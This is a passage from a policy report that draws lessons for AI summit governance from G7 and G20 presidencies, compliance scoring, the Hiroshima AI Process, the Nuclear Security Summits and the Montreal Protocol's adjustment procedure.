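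WAICO's members and Pax Silica's signatories have not had equal chances to host the AI summits. The United Kingdom and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, and India signed while hosting its summit, as Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* reported. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that the Commission signed in June on behalf of the EU, which includes France, the remaining host. None of the 37 WAICO signatories that SESEC names has hosted a summit, and the next two hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, are not among them. Because the host chooses the theme and the guest list, WAICO's members could reasonably come to see the summits as belonging to the Pax Silica group unless a WAICO member hosts one.

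## The G7 and G20 under rotating presidencies

Governments that chair the G7 and the G20 choose the theme and the extra guests almost as freely as hosts of the AI summits do. Neither group has a treaty or a permanent secretariat. Yet in most years their leaders adopt a long text that officials have negotiated line by line, and researchers have tracked for decades how members act on these texts.

### How the text gets written

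The G7 presidency passes between members in a fixed order each 1 January. The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Its presidency rotates among five regional groups, under principles that leaders agreed at Cannes in 2011. In both forums, the country taking over the presidency announces its priorities, schedules the meetings and drafts the summit text.

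Each leader appoints a sherpa, the official who negotiates the summit text on the leader's behalf. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of members, describes the process below leader level. Finance ministries run a separate track, led by their own deputies. Specialists from each government settle what they can in working groups, of which the G20 had 21 in 2025. Ministers then meet on many of the subjects, and the sherpas negotiate whatever is still in dispute before the leaders arrive. Leaders adopt the result by consensus.

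India's presidency in 2023 shows how much work reaching agreement can take. Russia and China rejected any wording that criticised the war in Ukraine, so ministerial meetings repeatedly ended with a chair's summary. The Indian sherpa, Amitabh Kant, said that the leaders' text took 15 drafts and more than 200 hours of negotiation. He credited officials from Indonesia, the previous host, and from Brazil and South Africa, the next two, with helping to find a compromise.

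The texts also tend to grow. In *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (2025), John Kirton, director of the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, compared a draft from the second half of October with the declaration that leaders adopted in Johannesburg up to five weeks later. The text had grown from 7,770 words to 10,940, and from 136 commitments to 195. Kirton judged 70% of the final commitments weak, because governments mostly promised to carry on as before. One would expect this when every working group has an item to protect and adding a sentence is easier than refusing one.

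A presidency that can't get members to agree on a communiqué can issue other documents instead. The G7 summit that Canada hosted at Kananaskis in June 2025 ended without a leaders' communiqué, which the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* attributes to divisions between the United States and the other members. Canada issued a chair's summary and got leaders to agree to short statements on single subjects, such as AI and critical minerals. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, record a 68% fall in the number of commitments.

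### The troika and the borrowed secretariat

The G20 made its troika of successive hosts official at Cannes so that they would coordinate their plans. In a survey answered by 20 of the 21 members, fewer than half agreed that the troika and the rotating presidency had been effective in following up on past commitments. Some members wanted the three hosts to set joint goals for several years, but many others objected that each presidency should keep the right to choose its own agenda. About 70% complained that the G20 has no complete archive of its own documents, and many officials look them up in a database at the University of Toronto. Even so, 80% were content with the current level of informality, which they think lets the group act fast in a crisis.

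International organisations do much of the work of a secretariat. They write background papers, keep track of what earlier hosts agreed and check on progress. The OECD does the most, and is the closest thing the two groups have to a permanent staff. In 2019, for instance, Japan's G20 presidency turned the OECD's new AI Principles into the G20 AI Principles. China, Russia and India, which do not belong to the OECD, thereby accepted wording written by a group of mostly rich countries. This is one of the clearest cases of a summit carrying an AI text from one forum into another, and three quarters of the members surveyed called it a milestone.

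A forum that relies on OECD staff may inherit other countries' distrust of the OECD, which answers to its own members. Eight of the G20's 19 countries are not OECD members. OECD staff ran the G20's long negotiations on taxing multinational companies, which came to include more than 130 countries. Many developing countries still felt that the OECD's members had dominated the talks, and in 2023 they won a vote in the UN General Assembly to begin work on a separate tax convention.

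### How researchers score the promises

Two linked research groups in Toronto measure whether members keep their promises. The G7 group has published an annual report since 1996, relying on volunteers, including scholars and students, and the G20 group uses the same method. Wu and Kaur (2025) explain the method in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*.

Analysts first count the commitments in a summit's documents. A commitment has to be a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent". They then pick a sample to reflect the range of the agenda and the host's priorities. They choose promises on which they can measure performance and on which members can make some progress within a year. For each promise, every member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite.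 The analysts average these scores and convert the average *S* into a percentage *P*:

P = 50 × (S + 1)

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the latest G7 result, and Wu and Kaur the latest for the G20. The table adds a count of the individual scores behind each average.

| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments made | 148 | 174 |
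| Commitments assessed | 20 | 13 |
| Average | +0.61, or 80% | +0.40, or 70% |
| Full compliance (+1) | 106 of 160 scores (66%) | 135 of 272 scores (50%) |
| Partial compliance (0) | 45 (28%) | 112 (41%) |
| No compliance (−1) | 9 (6%) | 25 (9%) |
| Best result | Four commitments at 100% | Supply chains for clean energy, 93% |
| Worst result | Roadmap for critical minerals markets, 31% | Humanitarian aid to Gaza and Lebanon, 48% |

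The G7 figure is low by recent standards, since the four summits from 2021 to 2024 scored between 90% and 96%. The G20 figure is close to that group's long-run average of 71%.

Partial compliance earns half credit, so a score can be higher than the share of promises members fully kept. A government that started on every promise and finished none would score 50%. In the Rio sample, members scored 70% but fully kept only half of their promises.

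Compliance varies by subject. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, reports averages of 81% on macroeconomic policy and 76% on financial regulation, against 67% on trade, 65% on gender equality and 60% on crime and corruption. Subjects that fall to an established organisation, as labour does to the International Labour Organization, average 74%, but this is only three points above the overall figure, too small a difference to prove much. Other analysts in the same project link higher compliance on several subjects to ministers' meetings, and on climate they also link it to short deadlines.

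Kirton also finds that, on balance, subjects with more commitments have higher compliance, and takes this as support for longer texts. But causation could easily run the other way, since leaders probably make the most commitments on subjects where their governments already agree and their ministries are already working.

### Whether the scores show that summits matter

The analysts choose which commitments to assess, and the sample is small. They assessed 14% of the commitments from Kananaskis and 7% of those from Rio. The direction of the resulting bias isn't clear, because they exclude both promises that take longer than a year, which include some of the hardest, and promises that nobody can measure, which include some of the emptiest. Assessing a random sample as well would help to show which way the results are biased.

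Easy promises are a bigger problem. The four Kananaskis commitments with perfect scores were to take actions that support biodiversity, promote investment in quantum technology, keep working with developing countries on infrastructure, and strengthen border management. Almost any active government does something under each of those headings in a year. The only commitment in the sample that called for a particular new document, a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum criteria, scored lowest, and no member got full marks on it.

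The G7's record of keeping its AI commitments is weak evidence of how members would treat a promise to restrict advanced AI. According to the G7 Research Group, members have complied with their AI commitments at an average of 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for commitments on all subjects. But the AI commitments the group assessed from the Kananaskis summit were to keep funding AI adoption by small firms and to use AI in energy systems, both of which governments were already keen to do.

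Analysts also give credit for what a government did after a summit, whether or not the summit caused it. The Biden administration agreed to the Rio commitments in November 2024, two months before Donald Trump took office. The United States got full marks only for energy supply chains and fertiliser, two subjects that suited the new administration's own policies, and its overall score of 27% was the lowest of any member. On cutting greenhouse gases it received a 0, meaning partial compliance, which seems generous for a year when it began to leave the Paris Agreement.

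Hosts tend to score well too. Brazil ranked joint first on the Rio commitments, and Canada ranked second on those from Kananaskis. A host may try harder to keep promises it sponsored, and it is also likely to have put its existing policies on the agenda.

The scores are useful for comparing members that made the same promise, and they suggest that compliance can fall sharply after a change of government. But they are a poor measure of a summit's importance. The April 2009 London summit is often considered the most important of the 19 G20 summits in Kirton's table, yet it has the lowest compliance, at 60%.

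### The crisis of 2008 and the Financial Stability Board

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and again in London the following April. There they agreed on a $1.1 trillion package to support the world economy, much of it through the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They also pledged not to raise new trade barriers and asked three organisations, including the OECD, to report regularly on whether members were keeping that pledge.

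The South African G20 Presidency's review credits swift G20 action with preventing a deeper downturn, and members rank this among the group's greatest achievements. That may give the G20 too much credit. China announced its huge stimulus programme several days before the Washington summit, so the summit's communiqué did not prompt it. By March 2009 the World Bank had also found that 17 of the 20 members had adopted measures restricting trade since pledging not to, though the world avoided anything like the tariff wars of the 1930s.

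The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is better evidence of what the summits added. In 1999 the G7's finance ministers set up a small Financial Stability Forum, where regulators from rich countries shared information. The leaders in Washington called for it to admit emerging economies. In London they turned it into the FSB, with every G20 country as a member, a wider mandate and a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The board coordinates national regulators and the bodies that write financial standards. It can't force anyone to adopt a rule, but since 2011 it has published a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and regulators require those banks to hold more capital.

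Leaders thus used a forum without staff to create a body with its own staff. The American, British, Canadian and South Korean governments hosted the first five summits, and work on bank regulation continued from one summit to the next. It helped that all the members feared the same thing and that their regulators already knew one another, but neither is nearly as true for advanced AI.

### The handover from South Africa to the United States

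The G20 seemed fairly good at continuity before 2025. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the presidency in turn from 2022, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found their summits remarkably consistent, repeatedly addressing debt, reform of the international financial institutions and wider representation. But these four governments wanted similar things, and the next host's different aims were a much harder test of the troika.

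The United States belonged to the troika in 2025 as the incoming host, but it did not attend the Johannesburg summit that November. Kirton calls this the first full boycott by any member. IPS's *South Africa's G20 Presidency* (2025) reports that American diplomats also told other governments not to sign a communiqué, arguing that without American agreement South Africa could issue only a chair's statement.

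South Africa had the other governments adopt a full declaration at the start of the first session, before anyone could reopen the text. Argentina's foreign minister said that his country could not endorse it. It is therefore debatable whether the declaration was adopted by consensus, and the G20 has no charter that could settle the question. The IEJ, a South African research institute, still expects negotiators in the UN and other forums to draw on the wording (*Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report*, 2026). South Africa handed over the presidency the week after the summit, at a meeting between junior officials at the foreign ministry.

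In July 2025, Creamer Media's *US eyes back-to-basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency next year* (2025) reported that the American government planned to shrink the G20 to the leaders' summit and the finance track, dropping the other working groups and ministers' meetings, including those on health, energy and the environment. But when sherpas met in Washington in December, the United States set up four working groups, on deregulation, energy, new technology and trade, according to Asianet Newsable's *US hosts G20 Sherpa meet sans South Africa, signals new G20 era*. South Africa had run 15 groups in the sherpa track alone, plus three task forces, one of them on AI.

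South Africa was missing from that December meeting because the United States had not invited it. Trump accused its government of persecuting white Afrikaners, which the government denies. New Kerala's *US Launches "New G20" Amid Trump's Sharp Recalibration* notes that the exclusion broke with the custom of including the outgoing host, so for the second year in a row one of the troika's three governments was absent. The proposal to give the AI summits their own troika would need to address this problem.

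The exclusion lasted all year. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported on 30 October that the United States had still left South Africa off the invitation list for the leaders' summit, due in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and had added Poland. German chancellor Friedrich Merz had asked the United States to invite South Africa, a founding member. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) quotes the South African ambassador in Washington as saying that his government was already talking to the United Kingdom, the 2027 host.

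In early December it emerged that the heads of the IMF and the World Bank were not invited either (Reuters, *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026). *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) adds the UN to the list. The IMF's managing director had attended every G20 leaders' summit since taking office in 2019.

There is a reasonable case for narrowing the G20's agenda. In the members' survey, 80% were unhappy with the number of working groups in the sherpa track, and most wanted fewer priorities and shorter declarations. Tran, a former deputy director at the IMF, argued after Johannesburg that a narrower agenda could make the Miami summit more relevant than the one before it if the American government was willing to negotiate. But nearly all members also wanted the IMF, the World Bank and the UN to stay involved, and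 nobody who complained about overcrowding proposed leaving out a member.

The guest list is also fairly long. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the G20 had become "the G100" after 42 countries sent delegations to Johannesburg, according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*. Reuters reports that 34 are expected in Miami, including 12 to 14 observers, although members agreed in 2010 to invite no more than five guests.

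T20 South Africa's *G20* raised the possibility of a "lost year" on subjects such as climate and sustainable finance. Some of the loss may be temporary, since Reuters reports that Britain privately plans to bring the IMF and World Bank back in 2027 and put debt on the agenda. Rotation limits how long any one host can exclude a subject or a member, but the precedent that a host can decide whether to invite a founding member is harder to undo.

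### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's main text on AI has passed through several presidencies and shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of rotating them. Japan held the presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, months after ChatGPT's release, G7 leaders told their ministers to begin talks on generative AI. The talks produced eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the leaders published on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit.

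Under the voluntary code, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, report publicly on what the systems can and can't do, share information about incidents and protect their models from theft. The code also covers labels for AI-generated content, safety research and the protection of personal data. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it sets no risk thresholds. But officials had only about five months to write it, and seven governments and the EU would surely have needed longer to agree on thresholds.

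Japan's presidency ended two months later, and without monitoring, the code could easily have been forgotten. During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 had the OECD design and test a reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, under Canada's presidency. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. Organisations fill it in voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers so that anyone can compare them. The OECD does not audit the answers.

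About twenty organisations took part in the first round, the results of which the OECD published in spring 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and many Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. The strong Japanese turnout suggests that a former host can keep a project going at home after its presidency has ended. None of the leading Chinese developers took part. In 2024 Japan had also started a Friends Group for governments that support the process. The group began with 49 countries and regions, so the process reaches beyond the G7, although it does not include China.

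The May 2026 update came alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting, a month before leaders left the process out of their nine declarations at Évian. Tanner and colleagues list child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure among the AI subjects leaders discussed there. France had agreed to the process in 2023 and did not reject it in 2026, but it had other priorities as host, as it did when it left risk thresholds out of the Paris AI summit.

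The omission doesn't end the reporting, since OECD staff can keep collecting companies' answers whatever leaders put in their declarations. But the answers may get worse over time, because reporting takes effort and exposes a company to criticism, and interest from heads of government is one of the few rewards for doing it well.

Japan put so much work into the Hiroshima Process partly because the presidency gave it a deadline, an audience and the prospect of a lasting text named after one of its cities. A permanent chair would have less reason to hurry. The next host gets little credit for maintaining a predecessor's project, so it mattered that the G7 passed the reporting to the OECD while Italy was still willing to help. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and will decide whether the process returns to the leaders' agenda.

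## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

The Nuclear Security Summits dealt with one subject, the risk that terrorists might get hold of the material for a nuclear bomb, whereas the G7 and the G20 take up dozens each year. Leaders of about fifty countries met four times between 2010 and 2016, hosted by three different governments, before the series ended. The series is the closest precedent for the AI summits, because leaders met under changing hosts to deal with a single technical danger.

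### Fifty leaders and one subject

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, US President Barack Obama proposed the first summit and set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material in the world within four years. This material is plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Terrorists almost certainly could not produce either, but a group that stole enough could plausibly build a crude bomb. HEU was in many places because during the Cold War both superpowers had helped other countries build research reactors that ran on it.

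Laura Holgate, the White House official who designed the summit, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that experts already knew how to protect weapons-usable nuclear material, but leaders lacked the will to make hard and often expensive decisions. Her team chose about fifty countries, which together hold more than 98% of the world's supply. They were far from like-minded, and included India and Pakistan as well as Israel and Egypt. The team held the summit outside the UN to keep the group small enough for a real discussion and to avoid the UN's negotiating procedures.

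| Summit | Countries | New at this summit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | Communiqué, work plan and national pledges |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | Gift baskets and national progress reports |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | Exercises in which leaders worked through a scenario |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | Plans for five existing bodies, and a contact group |

South Korea and the Netherlands kept the theme they inherited, unlike the hosts of the AI summits. The main addition was the security of radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, which terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb". Obama and Holgate stayed in office throughout, which gave the series continuity even as its hosts changed.

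The summits' narrow scope made agreement easier. The organisers left disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons to other forums, where governments had argued about them for decades. The first communiqué mentioned material in weapons, but the practical work dealt almost entirely with civilian material and did little about military stocks. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) estimates that armed forces hold about 83% of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

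### Communiqués, house gifts and gift baskets

Each summit produced a communiqué that every participant had to accept. The commitments were voluntary and full of caveats, and governments weakened them further in negotiation. American officials wanted leaders to declare in the 2016 communiqué that they had a responsibility for nuclear security that they could not delegate. After negotiations with other governments, the sentence read, "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

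The organisers therefore also asked each government to bring its own pledge, which diplomats called a house gift. A country might promise to return its highly enriched uranium to the United States or Russia, ratify a treaty or train border guards. No other government had to agree. American embassies had spent months asking for many of these pledges and offering technical help. From 2012, groups of governments also made joint pledges, called gift baskets, on subjects such as smuggling and insider threats.

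Tobey, who ran American nuclear security programmes under George W. Bush, explains that separate pledges suited nuclear security because a country loses little by going first. If it guards its uranium better, it becomes somewhat safer even if nobody else does the same. Arms control and cuts in carbon emissions are different, because a country that acts alone may fall behind its rivals. Limits on advanced AI probably resemble arms control in this way, while shared testing methods or incident reports look more like nuclear security.

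Governments reported on their own pledges at the next summit. All 53 participants published at least one progress report. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly note in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) that governments rejected a common reporting form before the Seoul summit. The reports therefore vary a great deal, which makes countries hard to compare.

### One gift basket, from The Hague to Vienna

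At the 2014 summit in The Hague, 35 countries signed a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security implementation, sponsored by the Dutch government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had long published guidance on protecting nuclear material, but countries did not have to follow it. The signatories promised to do so. The *INFCIRC 869 Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), counts the statement among the summits' most important results.

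The statement contains four commitments and fourteen optional actions. Signatories subscribe to the IAEA's basic principles of nuclear security and promise to meet the intent of its more detailed recommendations. They also promise to keep improving, for instance by inviting foreign experts to review their arrangements, and to ensure that those in charge of security are demonstrably competent. In an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report, Holgate argues that this essentially made the guidance binding within each country. That seems too strong, since the pledge was political and "meet the intent" gives governments wide discretion.

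The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel signed the statement in 2014. The other four nuclear-armed states at the summits, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, did not. If the Dutch had needed consensus, any of those four could have blocked or weakened it.

In October 2014 the Dutch mission in Vienna asked the IAEA to send the statement to all its members. The agency published it as an information circular, a document that shares governments' statements without adopting them as agency policy. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) lists the original 35 subscribers and records that Switzerland joined in February 2020. Jordan had become the 36th subscriber in November 2015, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, and China and India followed around the 2016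 summit. Winning over China and India was a success, but all four latecomers had taken part in the summits, so opening the statement to every IAEA member seems to have attracted few outsiders, if any.

The statement has since received little attention. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, writes that the idea of demonstrable competence seems to have disappeared entirely from discussions of nuclear security. The IAEA carried out three expert reviews of countries' physical protection in 2024, down from five or six annually before the pandemic.

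Governments turned eleven gift baskets into IAEA circulars, and most of these are now dormant. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, names three that still produce results: one on insider threats, led by Belgium and the United States; one on transport, led by the United Kingdom; and one on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium, led by Norway. A symposium on insider threats in March 2024 drew participants from more than 50 countries. Three cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a gift basket needs a government willing to keep organising meetings after the signing.

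### What governments did

Governments kept most of their early pledges. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that they had completed about 60% of the 2010 national pledges after a year, and the US-Korea Institute (2012) put the share at about 80% by February 2012. Just before the last summit, the White House (2016) counted over 260 national pledges from the first three meetings and said governments had fulfilled more than three quarters of them. The White House was not a neutral judge, but the independent figures are similar. They are also stricter than the G7 and G20 scores, which give half credit for work in progress.

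The total number of pledges is less certain. Tobey counts nearly 300 national commitments over the four summits, while Kutchesfahani and colleagues went through each country's reports for separate actions and count more than 935. Tobey warns that it is hard to tell a new commitment from work already under way.

The clearest result is the removal of bomb material, which is hard to reverse, unlike a training course or a new regulation. According to Neakrase, fifteen countries gave up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years. Tobey counts thirteen countries and Taiwan that got rid of their highly enriched uranium (HEU). More than three tonnes of material went to safer storage in the United States or Russia. South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe no longer have any HEU.

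The summits can account for only about half of the fall that their supporters often cite, from more than 50 countries with weapons-usable material to 22, because the higher figure dates from before the summits began.

The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, agreed in 1979, mainly covered material being transported between countries. In 2005 its parties adopted an amendment extending it to civilian material in storage and use, and to nuclear facilities. The amendment needed about 100 ratifications, which it reached just before the final summit, and it took effect in May 2016.

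### How much would have happened anyway

Work on nuclear security was well advanced before Obama took office. American programmes dating from 1991 had paid for better protection at 148 Russian nuclear sites by the end of 2008. They had also converted 52 research reactors in 30 countries to uranium unsuitable for bombs. At the first summit, some governments pledged steps they had already taken. The United Kingdom's pledges included ratifying a UN convention on nuclear terrorism, which it had done in September 2009.

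Countries outside the summits made progress too. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list fourteen countries that gave up their HEU between December 2010 and August 2017, and five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in the summits. Progress slowed on one measure, the conversion of reactors to safer fuel. Operators converted only nine reactors between 2009 and 2014, half as many as in the previous five years, although more reactors closed and some of the remaining ones were technically harder to convert.

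Ratifications of the amendment allow a rough test of the summits' effect. Kutchesfahani and colleagues' figures imply that 34 states ratified it before the first summit, or about seven a year, and that about eleven a year did so from then until 2016. Of the 35 summit participants that had not ratified before the first summit, about 30 had done so by mid-2018, compared with fewer than half of the non-participants that had not yet ratified. Participants were more likely to have nuclear facilities and so had more reason to ratify, which must explain some of the gap. The summits probably sped up ratification, but a good part of the increase would have happened without them.

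Tobey gives the most convincing account of what the summits added. Many projects to remove material or convert reactors were ready in 2010 but lacked final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. Leaders who were about to meet Obama wanted something to announce, which gave officials a deadline. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, called this an "action forcing event". On this account, the summits sped up work that governments already knew how to do, and they would have achieved much less without prepared projects. This matters for AI because governments have not yet agreed on what a dangerous capability is or how to test for it.

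### The last summit and the handover

Russia, which holds more nuclear material than any other country, told the United States in 2014 that it would not attend the 2016 summit. Its foreign ministry complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered in the work of bodies such as the IAEA, and that the agenda was exhausted. The war in Ukraine and Obama's poor relations with Vladimir Putin surely mattered too. Tobey observes that Obama's personal appeal helped attract participants in 2010 but had become a liability by the last summit.

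Other governments were also tired of the summits. The Belgian sherpa, who had been through four of them with four different prime ministers, compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it."

At the final meeting, leaders agreed to action plans for five existing bodies, with 137 commitments in all. The plans set out what the summit countries would push for as members, through each body's normal procedures, but did not bind the bodies themselves. The table shows the later condition of each body, based mostly on Holgate's 2025 assessment.

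| Body | Work on nuclear security | Later condition |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Oversees a binding resolution on keeping weapons material from terrorists | Mandate runs to 2032, but disputes among the great powers hamper its experts |
| IAEA | Guidance, expert reviews and ministers' meetings | Donors are fewer; ministers could not agree on a declaration in 2024 |
| Interpol | Police cooperation against smuggling | Still trains investigators and issues notices about smugglers |
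| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Joint exercises among more than 80 countries | Suspended, because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together |
| Global Partnership | Money and projects to secure weapons material | Has turned to chemical and biological threats |

The trouble at the IAEA began within months, at a ministers' meeting in December 2016. American diplomats hoped to base the declaration on the action plan and to continue the custom of bringing pledges, but they largely failed. Holgate, who was the American ambassador there at the time, writes in her 2018 essay that the arguments came from essentially the same countries that had been most active at the summits. Their leaders had agreed in Washington, but she says their diplomats in Vienna repeated familiar positions on funding, military material and disarmament. She therefore does not blame the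 IAEA's larger membership, which was about 170 countries compared with about 50 at the summits.

Forty countries, Interpol and the UN also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group to keep the summit officials in touch. It was open to any country that supported its aims. Members were to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference, according to World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series*, and they could recommend another summit to their leaders. In 2016 Tobey thought the group might prove to be one of the summits' most important achievements if senior American diplomats gave it sustained attention. Neakrase reports that it struggled to keep senior officials involved and went dormant during the pandemic, and by 2025 Holgate was calling it "moribund".

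### Whether the momentum lasted

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published an index of countries' nuclear security since 2012. Its 2020 edition found that progress had slowed sharply after 2018, and Neakrase linked this to the loss of the summits as a driving force. In 2023, NTI found that 21 countries with nuclear facilities had regressed on measures that reassure others, such as publishing information and inviting reviews, while only seven had improved. By Neakrase's count, only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016.

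The latest edition, NTI's *What the data shows* (2026), records a 10-point drop for the United States, the largest for any country in the index's history. Russia lost seven points. But among the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, scores rose in ten, fell in eight and stayed the same in four. NTI also names twelve countries, including Ghana, Jordan and the United Kingdom, as a new group of leaders on nuclear security.

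The end of the summits does not explain the whole decline. The pandemic interrupted inspections and meetings, Russia occupied a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and NTI attributes part of the American decline to executive orders in 2025 that weakened the independence of the country's nuclear regulator. The countries that could most easily give up their HEU had also already done so. Holgate and Neakrase have both worked for NTI, which campaigns for more attention to nuclear security, so they may be inclined to see neglect. However, the failures they describe, such as a contact group that no longer meets, are matters of fact.

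The amended convention has held up better. It required a review conference five years after it took effect, regardless of whether leaders were still interested in the subject. The parties met in 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still adopted a substantive document by consensus. A majority then asked for another conference, which is due in 2027.

Gift baskets have also continued on a small scale. When ministers at a 2024 IAEA meeting failed to agree, more than 70 countries instead supported a statement by the meeting's two presidents. At least 25 countries endorsed each of two new joint statements on nuclear energy.

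### The dispute over ending the series

The summits were regular and finite, which Tobey calls an unusual combination. One view is that the planned end helped, because leaders will put up with a demanding subject for a few years if they know it will stop, and a last meeting gives officials a final deadline. At The Hague, Obama urged the other leaders to speed up so that "we finish strong in 2016", and the ratifications arrived in time. The evidence on pledges is less clear. Tobey counts only about a dozen new national commitments in 2016, compared with more than 100 at each of the two previous summits, but Kutchesfahani and colleagues put the 2016 figure above 100 as well.

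The opposing view is that leaders ended the summits before anything could replace them. Shortly before the last summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2016 Washington Summit* warned that no mechanism existed to continue the work in a concerted way. The action plans and the contact group were meant to address that concern, but no leader was waiting for results from either. By 2018, in Holgate's experience, working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged.

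The decision to plan an end to the summits looks easier to defend than the way their work was handed over. A fifth summit in 2018 would have met without Russia and with much wearier leaders, and depended on an American president with no stake in Obama's project. But the organisers handed most of the work to bodies where the old disputes were still going on, and to a group that relied on its members' enthusiasm. The work lasted where participants were legally required to meet again or where a government had taken charge of it.

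Tobey suggested a compromise in which leaders would return to the subject every four years alongside a G20 summit. That would have limited the fatigue, but attention to nuclear security would have depended on whichever country held the G20 presidency. Neakrase wants the parties to the amended convention to agree on regular review conferences, with each one setting the date of the next. Presidents and prime ministers would rarely attend, so the conferences could more easily keep governments discussing nuclear security than get a reluctant one to act.

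## Ozone and climate treaty conferences

The amended nuclear convention gives its parties a legal reason to meet again every few years. The parties to the ozone and climate treaties meet every year, usually with a new host, and each system has a permanent secretariat, in Nairobi for ozone and in Bonn for climate. Both systems began with a framework treaty, which sets a general aim and commits governments to keep meeting but leaves specific limits for later. Countries have since almost stopped using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two thirds since 1990. The shared format can't explain that difference, so it must come from the more detailed rules, the problems themselves, or both.

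### From Vienna to Montreal

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. Governments were still divided over controls when they met in Vienna in March 1985. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted others to follow. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its own companies room to grow.

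Governments adopted the Vienna Convention anyway. It committed them to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. They also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty under the convention. Two months later, British scientists reported the severe ozone loss over Antarctica that became known as the ozone hole.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to freeze their use of five CFCs, then cut it to half the 1986 level by the late 1990s. They also had to freeze their use of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. The limits were a compromise, and halving CFC use would only have slowed the damage to the ozone layer. Scientists had not yet confirmed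 that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the negotiators included a procedure for changing the limits as the evidence improved.

### Tighter limits without a new treaty

Normally each government must ratify a change to a treaty before the change binds it. This can take years and lets reluctant countries stay behind. The protocol's parties can avoid that through a procedure called adjustment, which works as follows under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in its current form:

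1. Panels of experts assess the science and the available technology at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
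4. The adjustment binds every party six months after it receives formal notice, including any that voted against.

The double majority dates from 1990. Before then, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the two thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the rich countries that used most of the chemicals. The newer rule prevents rich and developing countries from outvoting each other. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain for better terms.

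The table shows how quickly the parties tightened the limits on the original CFCs for developed countries.

| Meeting | Intermediate limits, as a share of 1986 use | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993 | 50% from mid-1998 |
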